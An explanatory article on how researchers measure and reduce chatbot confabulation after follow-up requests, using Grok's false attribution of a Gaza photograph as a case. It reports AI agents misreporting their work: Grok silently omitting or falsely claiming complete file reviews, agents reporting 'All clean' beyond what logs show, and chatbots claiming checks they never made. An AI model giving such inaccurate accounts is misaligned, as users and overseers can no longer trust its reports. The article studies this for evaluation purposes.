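Researchers can already measure most of what goes wrong when a user asks a chatbot for more detail. They can check the new claims against sources, ask the same question several times to see whether the model is guessing, and compare its statements about its confidence and its work with the evidence. No one appears to have combined these methods to test Grok on follow-up questions, but a fairly simple experiment could do so.

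### Checking individual claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so marking the whole answer right or wrong reveals little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split chatbots' biographies of 183 people into atomic claims and looked for support for each one in Wikipedia. An answer's score is

supported claims / all claims

A model's score is averaged over the questions it answers, excluding those it declines. Human checkers gave ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity's search-based chatbot 71.5%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automated version.

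SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague ones to make sense on their own, removes those irrelevant to the question, and then searches Google for evidence. According to *FactAlign* (2024), SAFE's prompts ask for as many details and examples as possible. They are therefore similar to a request to "go deeper", but within a single turn. HalluHard applies claim checking to whole conversations.

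SAFE also rewards answers for containing enough facts. If S claims are supported and the target is K, recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This can hide a drop in accuracy when a chatbot elaborates. In the earlier invented example, a request for more detail increased the number of claims in the answer from 10 to 30. With K = 20, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.89, although precision falls from 90% to 80%. A test of follow-ups should therefore report the accuracy of the new claims separately.

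Padding can also raise a score. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could exceed 80% precision. They propose counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a successor to SAFE, excludes unverifiable claims, such as opinions.

Newer scoring methods are still sensitive to how testers set them up. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims less than half the time. When they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points because claims the article didn't support counted as errors.

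Splitting an answer into claims doesn't show what the answer left out, so it can miss an earlier false claim that a chatbot has dropped without retracting. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave AI judges answers that covered only half of a reference text. When GPT-4.1 split the answer into claims, it marked 16% of these answers as incomplete. When it split the reference and looked for each part in the answer, it marked 87% as incomplete. A tester studying follow-ups can likewise split the first reply into claims and look for each one in the second.

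### Sampling repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this to measure confabulation without an outside source. The paper uses "confabulation" more narrowly than usual, for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

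The software asks the same question several times and groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. If P(C | x) is the probability that the answer to question x has meaning C, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C | x) × ln P(C | x)

where the sum runs over all the meanings found. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples with each meaning can stand in for P(C | x).

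Suppose a tester asks ten times where a minor officer was born. The model answers York four times, Leeds three times, Hull twice and Derby once. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

The score would be 0 if all ten answers matched and about 2.30 if all ten differed. A score of 1.28 suggests that the model has no reliable answer, even though any one reply might have sounded certain.

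Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

The method fails when a model repeats the same error, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that, on the same scale, the method scored 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples but only 36% to 54% for errors that models repeated in every sample. Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors.

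A second model can help catch errors that one model repeats, because different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. But agreement between two models doesn't prove an answer is right. Grok and Le Chat both wrongly placed the photograph of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen.

Follow-up questions may make samples more likely to repeat the same error. If the conversation already names the wrong commander, all ten samples may describe that man. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a related effect within single replies by small Qwen models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in a run. Testers should therefore also sample the question in a new chat, where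 the earlier answer can't influence the result.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Sampling measures uncertainty that a model may not express, but users see only the confidence in the model's wording. To measure calibration, a tester can ask the model for a probability for each claim and compare those probabilities with how often the claims are correct. AA-Omniscience's scores don't use stated confidence.

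Calibration error groups claims by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both calibration error and Brier score. Suppose a model makes 100 new claims, of which 70 are true, and assigns each a probability of 90%. Its calibration error is 20 points and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it had assigned each claim 70%, its calibration error would be zero, but its Brier score would still be 0.21.

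A Brier score also improves when a model gives higher confidence to its true claims than to its false ones. If the model gave 90% confidence to 50 claims and 50% to the other 50, and 45 of the first group and 25 of the second were true, its calibration error would again be zero, but its Brier score would fall to 0.17. This model would be more useful because a reader would know which claims to check first.

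Tests of follow-up questions should mainly check whether a model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. If a model states 90% confidence throughout while its accuracy drops from 90% in the first reply to 75% in the new claims, it has become overconfident by 15 points. But asking for probabilities may make a model more cautious, so testers should also have people rate the confidence of replies written without that request.

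### Comparing reports with logs

A tester can check a chatbot's account of its work by listing every action the chatbot claims and looking for each one in the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) makes this easier by translating an agent's plan, log and final report into the same six types of action before comparing them.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on twelve models, including Grok 4.6, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked the models to review sets of files, such as a code repository or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Software then checked the log for the files each model had opened. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the log contained a single line that appeared in no other file.

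Grok opened every file in only 18 of 100 runs. In the other 82, it admitted that its review was incomplete 20 times, failed to mention this 54 times and falsely claimed a complete review eight times. Among incomplete runs, its rate of explicit false claims (9.8%) was the lowest of the twelve models, but its rate of silent omissions (65.9%) was the highest. False claims and omissions together made 75.6% of its incomplete reviews misleading, compared with 80.4% for all the models combined.

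A test that counted only false statements would therefore have made Grok look far more reliable than the other models. Across all models, runs that didn't mention the gap also missed more of the faults that the researchers had planted in the files, 42.0% compared with 32.4% for runs that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed these tasks to demand thorough reading, and Grok was working as a coding agent, so the rates don't apply directly to its chats.

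A report can be inaccurate even when the log contains the action it describes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that reports often cite a real action but claim a broader result than it produced. In one case, an agent reported "All clean" when the log showed only that a run had finished, not that it had found no errors. A chatbot could similarly run one search and report that "all sources confirm" its answer.

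### Finding where an error began

If a second reply contains a false claim, the model may have invented it in that reply or built it on a mistake in the first. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges can tell the difference. The judge reads a record of an agent's work, marks the earliest false turn as the root, and marks later errors that follow from it as "propagation".

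In an example from the judges' instructions, a user asks for a flight from London to Paris. The agent searches for flights to Berlin, finds one and presents it as a flight to Paris. The root error is the search for Berlin, which led to the false description of the flight.

To create records with known roots, the researchers altered one turn in a real record and adjusted the later turns to fit. They then tested 14 models on a mix of altered and unaltered records. The best model in English classified 72.36% of records correctly, and the best in Chinese classified 64.55% correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

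Finding the root was harder still. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in English, finding it in 76.16% of the altered records that it had already recognised as faulty. If a judge recognised 80% of faulty records and found the root in 76% of those, it would find the root in only about 61% of all faulty records. The models' average fell from 56.0% for obvious errors to 45.4% for subtle ones.

These results may not predict how well judges handle mistakes that agents make on their own. Qiu and colleagues tested the same models on a separate set of 693 agent records with naturally occurring errors, and accuracy on these was barely correlated with accuracy on the planted English errors (0.17). However, models that caught more of the planted errors tended to catch more of the natural ones.

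A tester who can rerun the conversation can better identify what caused a later error. If the first reply names the wrong commander, the tester can correct the name and resend the same follow-up several times. If the later error usually disappears, the wrong name probably caused it, but an error that remains must have another cause.

### A three-part test of "go deeper"

A tester could combine these methods by using the same seed questions in three conditions. For example, the chatbot could answer 200 questions about minor historical events, and the tester would save its answers.

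- **Go deeper:** The user replies to the saved answer with "go deeper". The chatbot can search if it chooses to.
- **New question:** In a new chat, the user asks a self-contained question that needs an answer as long as the "go deeper" reply. It names the topics of the saved answer and that reply, but none of their claims. Search is again optional.
- **Search required:** The user replies to the saved answer with "go deeper", and the software makes the chatbot search before answering.

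The tester checks every claim in the new reply that was not in the saved answer. For each false claim in the saved answer, the tester records whether the new reply repeats it, retracts it or omits it without comment. The tester should count retractions of true claims separately, since a chatbot that retracted everything would otherwise seem to correct all its mistakes. Finally, the tester looks in the log for every check that the chatbot says it made.

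Suppose the saved answers contain 2,000 claims, of which 90% are correct, leaving 200 false ones. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Go deeper | New question | Search required |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims that are correct | 78% | 84% | 91% |
| Old false claims repeated | 60% | 35% | 25% |
| Old false claims retracted | 5% | – | 40% |
| Claimed checks found in the log | 30 of 60 | 12 of 20 | 190 of 200 |

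After "go deeper", the chatbot's new claims are 12 points less accurate than its saved answers. Long answers to the new question, on the same topics, are six points less accurate than the saved answers, so length and obscure subject matter can't explain the other six points. Those could come from the earlier answer, the wording of the request, or the chatbot searching less often in a follow-up. Researchers could check the log for how often it searched, and rerun the conversations with the saved errors corrected to measure how much those errors mattered.

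The new question also gives a baseline for repeated errors, because the chatbot could not copy its earlier answer in a new chat. It still made 35% of its old mistakes again. After "go deeper", it repeated 60% of them, so the earlier answer accounts for about 25 percentage points. It retracted only 5% and dropped the other 35% without correcting them, so a user who had read those claims might still believe them.

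Requiring a search raised accuracy from 78% to 91%, which rules out that the answers were simply impossible to find. If accuracy had stayed at 78%, too little searching would not have been the main problem, and the tester would need to examine what the searches returned. The high share of confirmed checks in this arm is weak evidence of honesty, because the software made the chatbot search. The 30 missing checks after "go deeper" are better evidence of false reports.

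Outsiders could run a version of this test through Grok's API, but they would need the company's logs to test the @grok account in the same way.

### Errors by the judge

With 4,000 or more new claims in each arm, a tester would probably need an AI judge, and its mistakes could change the result. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, as the other 35% did have support.

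If the same rates held here and m is the accuracy that the judge reports, the corrected figure would be

0.97m + 0.35(1 − m)

This raises the "go deeper" figure from 78% to about 83% and the new-question figure from 84% to about 87%, so the gap between them shrinks from six percentage points to less than four.

The judge may also make more mistakes in one arm than another. When the chatbot has searched, its links could lead the judge to the evidence, while equally true claims from memory might seem unsupported. People should therefore check a random sample of accepted and rejected claims from each arm, without knowing which arm each claim came from. These people won't always agree with each other, since Amatya and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to only 78% of claims.

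### How many questions the test needs

Four thousand claims are not 4,000 independent pieces of evidence. If a chatbot confuses two battles, it may get a dozen claims wrong in one reply. The tester should calculate the difference between two arms for each seed question and then average those differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is about

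7.85 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between questions. If s is 25 points, detecting a six-point difference takes about 136 questions, and a three-point difference about 545. A small pilot study would give a realistic value for s.

Measuring repeated errors may take more questions, because only false claims count. If 98% of the claims in the saved answers were correct, 200 questions would produce only 40 old errors. The tester could plant more errors, but a model might detect a planted error more easily than one that comes from a gap in its own knowledge.

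Claimed checks may be even rarer. If a chatbot claimed 60 checks and all of them matched the log, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 5%.

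## What reduces confabulation, and what can a user do?

Developers can cut a chatbot's false claims by half or more, but the chatbot usually gives fewer correct answers as a result. Most of the evidence comes from asking other models single questions, so it is only an indirect guide to what happens when a user asks Grok to go deeper. Users can open the sources Grok cites for its new claims and look elsewhere when it cites none.

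### Training a model to decline

Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward a model for answering "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the scoring used in reinforcement learning so that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and declining to answer scored zero.

During training, the model answers each question several times, and attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. If every attempt is either wrong or "I don't know", the "I don't know" attempts score above average, so the model learns to decline that kind of question. In a group with one correct answer and one "I don't know", the "I don't know" scores below average, so the model learns to answer.

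The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The model received retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Right-or-wrong scoring | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Declining loses half a point | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| Declining scores zero (TruthRL) | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
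| Declining earns half a point | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Right-or-wrong scoring produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. With TruthRL, accuracy was about four points lower, but there were half as many errors. Giving the model half a point for declining removed a few more errors but lowered accuracy by another six points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for declining could reduce errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

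Without retrieved documents, TruthRL cut the average error rate of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 61.4% to 12.9% across four sets of questions, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. About 41% of the answers it still gave were wrong. A one-point penalty for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, so a user who needs greater reliability needs a model trained with a larger penalty.

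### Letting the user choose how cautious the model is

Ideally, a user could state the required accuracy in the prompt. Moon found that small open models barely respond to such a request without special training, and an earlier attempt to train this ability failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced that failure to a routine step in the training method.

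The method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half decline. The scores are −1 and 0 with a target of 50%, and −9 and 0 with a target of 90%. After the division, both pairs become −1 and +1, so a severe penalty produces the same training signal as a mild one.

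He and colleagues removed the division. To keep the largest penalties from dominating training, they also multiplied all the scores for a target p by (1 − p)ᵇ, gradually raising b from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile, because it scales the rewards and penalties for a given target equally.

Raising the accuracy target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions a small Qwen model declined from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the target. By rough calculation, wrong answers fell from 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers fell from 55% to 41%.

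The new training did much worse on obscure facts, which requests for more detail often lead to. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, a larger Qwen model answered only 8.3% correctly when it wasn't allowed to decline. Its accuracy fell short of the stated targets by an average of 37 points, the same as after ordinary training. The new training made the model decline more of these questions, but the answers it gave were no more reliable.

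Penalties can also make a model too cautious. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if answering every question would lose points on average, training can make the model less likely to answer any question. As it answers less often, it gets fewer chances to learn which questions it can answer. Meanwhile, its average score rises towards zero, which looks like progress. In one experiment, it took no more than ten training steps for a small model to stop answering questions it could still solve.

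Che and colleagues propose having the model always give an answer and a confidence figure during training. Software can then withhold low-confidence answers when people use the model. *CalibraRL* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for declining to answer according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question were correct. This reduced calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

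### Training on conversations

The experiments above used single questions. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on whole conversations in which the user revealed a task one piece at a time. In some conversations, they withheld a necessary piece and rewarded the model for declining to solve the task. Each reply became part of the context for the next turn, so the model could learn from the consequences of an early guess.

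Training raised the model's performance in these conversations from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate at which it correctly declined from 33.5% to 73.4%. But the experiment only tested whether the model could detect that the user had not yet supplied enough information. A user who says "go deeper" has usually supplied everything necessary, so the model has to detect a gap in its own knowledge instead, which may be harder to learn.

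### Confessions

A model could also report its failures after answering. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, when instructed to by a system message. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer did, and notes any uncertainties.

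A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the main answer's score. The model therefore loses no reward by admitting that it took a shortcut. In one example, a user asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, and its confession stated that it had not met the requirement.

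Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

Confessions mostly missed failures because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. They may therefore be better at exposing a false claim to have run a search than a wrong date that the model treats as correct. They also don't prevent failures. Each confession covers only the model's last answer, and OpenAI's announcement gives no results for a series of follow-up questions.

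### Reading signs of invention inside the model

Software can look for confabulation while a model is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to spot invented names, dates and citations from the model's internal activity. For each token, the simplest probe calculates

probability of invention = σ(w·h + b)

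Here h is the model's internal state at that token, training sets the values of w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This adds almost nothing to the computation needed to write the answer.

To train the probes, the team had models write long answers to prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude then searched the web and marked which details had support. Because the prompts asked for so much detail, the test is unusually relevant to requests to elaborate, although each conversation contained only one reply.

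The best probe scored an invented detail from Llama 3.3 70B higher than a genuine one about 90% of the time. A version of semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers, did so 71% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine details, the probe caught 72% of invented ones. In a reply with 32 genuine details and eight invented ones, it would flag about six of the invented details and three of the genuine ones.

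These figures depend on imperfect labels. When the researchers planted known errors in text, Claude's labelling process found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of unchanged details. The probes also mainly detect invented details, so they can miss a false connection between real ones. Grok made such a connection when it credited Rodi Said, a real Reuters photographer, with an Associated Press picture from Gaza.

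The researchers also used probe scores to make models stop and decline to answer. Without this safeguard, Llama attempted about 80% of short factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probes raised that share, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this trade-off impractical for real products.

Probes trained on one model also worked well on text from other models. In principle, someone outside SpaceXAI could run a Grok reply through an open model and read the probe's scores, but the experiment used only open models from other companies.

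### Checking a draft without seeing it

A model may state a fact correctly when asked about it directly and still get it wrong in a long answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues tried to use this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) by having a model check its own drafts. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft.

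In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. When Llama 65B, an early open model, answered similar list questions, only about 17% of the names it gave were correct. But it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about individual names.

The researchers compared ways of answering the checking questions. In the "joint" version, the draft stayed in the context. In the "factored" version, the model answered each question in a separate prompt that didn't contain the draft. A further version added an explicit comparison between the separate answers and the draft. For biographies, multiplying the average number of facts by the share that Wikipedia supported gives these approximate results:

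| Method | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint checking | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored checking | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored checking with comparison | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The last version halved the number of unsupported facts and lost only about half a supported fact per biography. On list questions, the best version lost a larger share of correct answers. It cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but also cut correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38. Every version also requires the model to generate more text.

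Answering the checking question separately from the draft matters because a wrong name left in the context becomes a likely answer. In a longer conversation, the software would also have to remove earlier replies that contain the name. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested only single requests, so they didn't directly measure the effect of removing them.

Separation can't supply knowledge the model lacks. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applied Chain-of-Verification without outside tools to predictions about chemicals and materials. Errors fell from 21.7% to 18.8% on questions about molecules but rose slightly, from 5.8% to 6.0%, on questions about crystals. The model could generate a good checking question and still lack the reference value needed to answer it.

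Later systems therefore give the checker its own tools. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for theoretical physics, separate reviewers try to rederive important results without relying on the original computations. If a reviewer rejects a step, the main model must correct it and redo any work that depended on it. The paper acknowledges that a reviewer can still miss an error.

### Telling a model not to invent things

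Users can easily add "don't make anything up" to a prompt, but evidence that this helps is weak. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar instruction in a chatbot for consumer complaints in India. The chatbot used Llama 3.1 8B and retrieved legal documents. A second model played the user in multi-turn conversations.

One version told the chatbot to stay within the documents and avoid speculation. Others added an editor to revise each reply, checked the reply's claims one by one, or divided the work among specialised roles such as paralegal and lawyer.

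| Version | Hallucinations per turn | Conversations with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chatbot | 0.82 | 60 |
| Told not to speculate | 0.77 | 63 |
| Editor | 0.45 | 57 |
| Claim-by-claim check | 0.59 | 50 |
| Specialised roles | 0.42 | 47 |

The instruction had no clear effect. Hallucinations per turn fell slightly across all turns combined, but the average of the per-conversation rates rose from 0.79 to 0.89. The editor and the division into roles roughly halved hallucinations per turn. But the software that counted hallucinations was unreliable. When people reviewed its work on another set of conversations, only about 55% of the passages it flagged were real errors.

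Clearer instructions about when to decline may work better. DeepSeek-V3 still guessed when told to answer only if it knew, but Moon's small models declined far more often when offered "I abstain" as a reply. Grok 4 also scored better when the question gave credit for declining. A user could therefore write, "If you can't find a source for a detail, say so and leave it out." This gives the model an alternative to guessing, but none of these experiments tested that sentence or measured its effect on a request to go deeper.

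### Why a longer answer seems more reliable

A user can't judge an elaboration by how convincing it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The study had 301 participants and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

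In the experiments on length, 179 participants saw explanations that were long, short or reduced to a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's explanations were typically 115, 34 and nine words long. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer.

The extra text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who read long explanations rated a right answer above a wrong one about 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only the statement of confidence and 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at about 75% to 78%, but users don't normally see them.

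Participants judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. The researchers simulated this by selecting the ratings in which the wording and confidence already matched. The models are now old, and participants judged answers to short-answer questions without looking anything up. The results therefore apply to someone who only reads a reply, and a person who opens its sources may do much better.

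Doubt alone was not enough to improve on a model's answers. When participants rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and chose another, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

### Checking one of Grok's answers

Grok claimed that the Associated Press photograph of a girl in Gaza City showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq. This is a useful example because the photograph's true source is known.

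**A user can list the new claims.** Across two replies, Grok claimed that Rodi Said had taken the picture, that it dated from 11 August 2014, and that Reuters and several fact-checks supported its account. Each claim needs separate evidence. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees that year, so a user who checked only that fact might have accepted the whole answer. Researchers split long answers into claims to score them, and the legal chatbot had fewer errors when software split its answers this way, but these studies didn't test whether the method helps ordinary users.

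**A user can ask Grok for the exact passage and a link for each claim.** The user can then search the linked page for the quoted sentence, whereas "Reuters and multiple fact-checks" is too vague to check. For a photograph, the user needs a page that shows the same picture with a caption. This advice rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence, and the passage Grok supplies may be invented, like the quotation in Full Fact's trial.

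**Users should open the link** and look for the particular claim, including its date and any qualifications. A page on the right subject may not support the claim. For example, a page of Said's photographs from 2014 would have confirmed that he was in the region, but it wouldn't have shown this girl. No experiment covered here measured how much users gain by opening links, but in HalluHard, models with search often cited real papers that didn't support their claims.

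If Grok provides no usable source, the claim is unconfirmed but could still be true. The user can search without Grok's help, as DW did with a reverse image search.

**A user can ask the key question again in a new conversation.** Uploading the picture and asking, "Who took this photograph, where and when?" is better than asking, "Is this Rodi Said's photograph of a Yazidi girl?", which puts the earlier answer back into the context. Chain-of-Verification is the closest test of this step. In it, checking with separate prompts worked better than joint checking, and open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions when the draft answer was absent. But software ran those checks, using a model from 2023.

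A new conversation can expose a guess. In the earlier example of an officer's birthplace, the model answered York 40% of the time, Leeds 30%, Hull 20% and Derby 10%. Two separate conversations would give the same answer only 30% of the time:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Three would all agree only 10% of the time. So disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since Grok returned to the Yazidi answer even after correcting it.

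**A chatbot's claim that it "checked" deserves no weight.** Grok used such wording for both its correct and its wrong answers about this photograph, and the tests of other models' false reports about their work also support ignoring it. A displayed list of search results is better evidence, but the user still has to open the pages.

Checking every detail of a long reply this way could take longer than researching the subject directly. A user with limited time can check only the claims that would change a decision. They can also replace "go deeper" with a narrower question, such as "Who took this photograph?", which should produce fewer claims to check.
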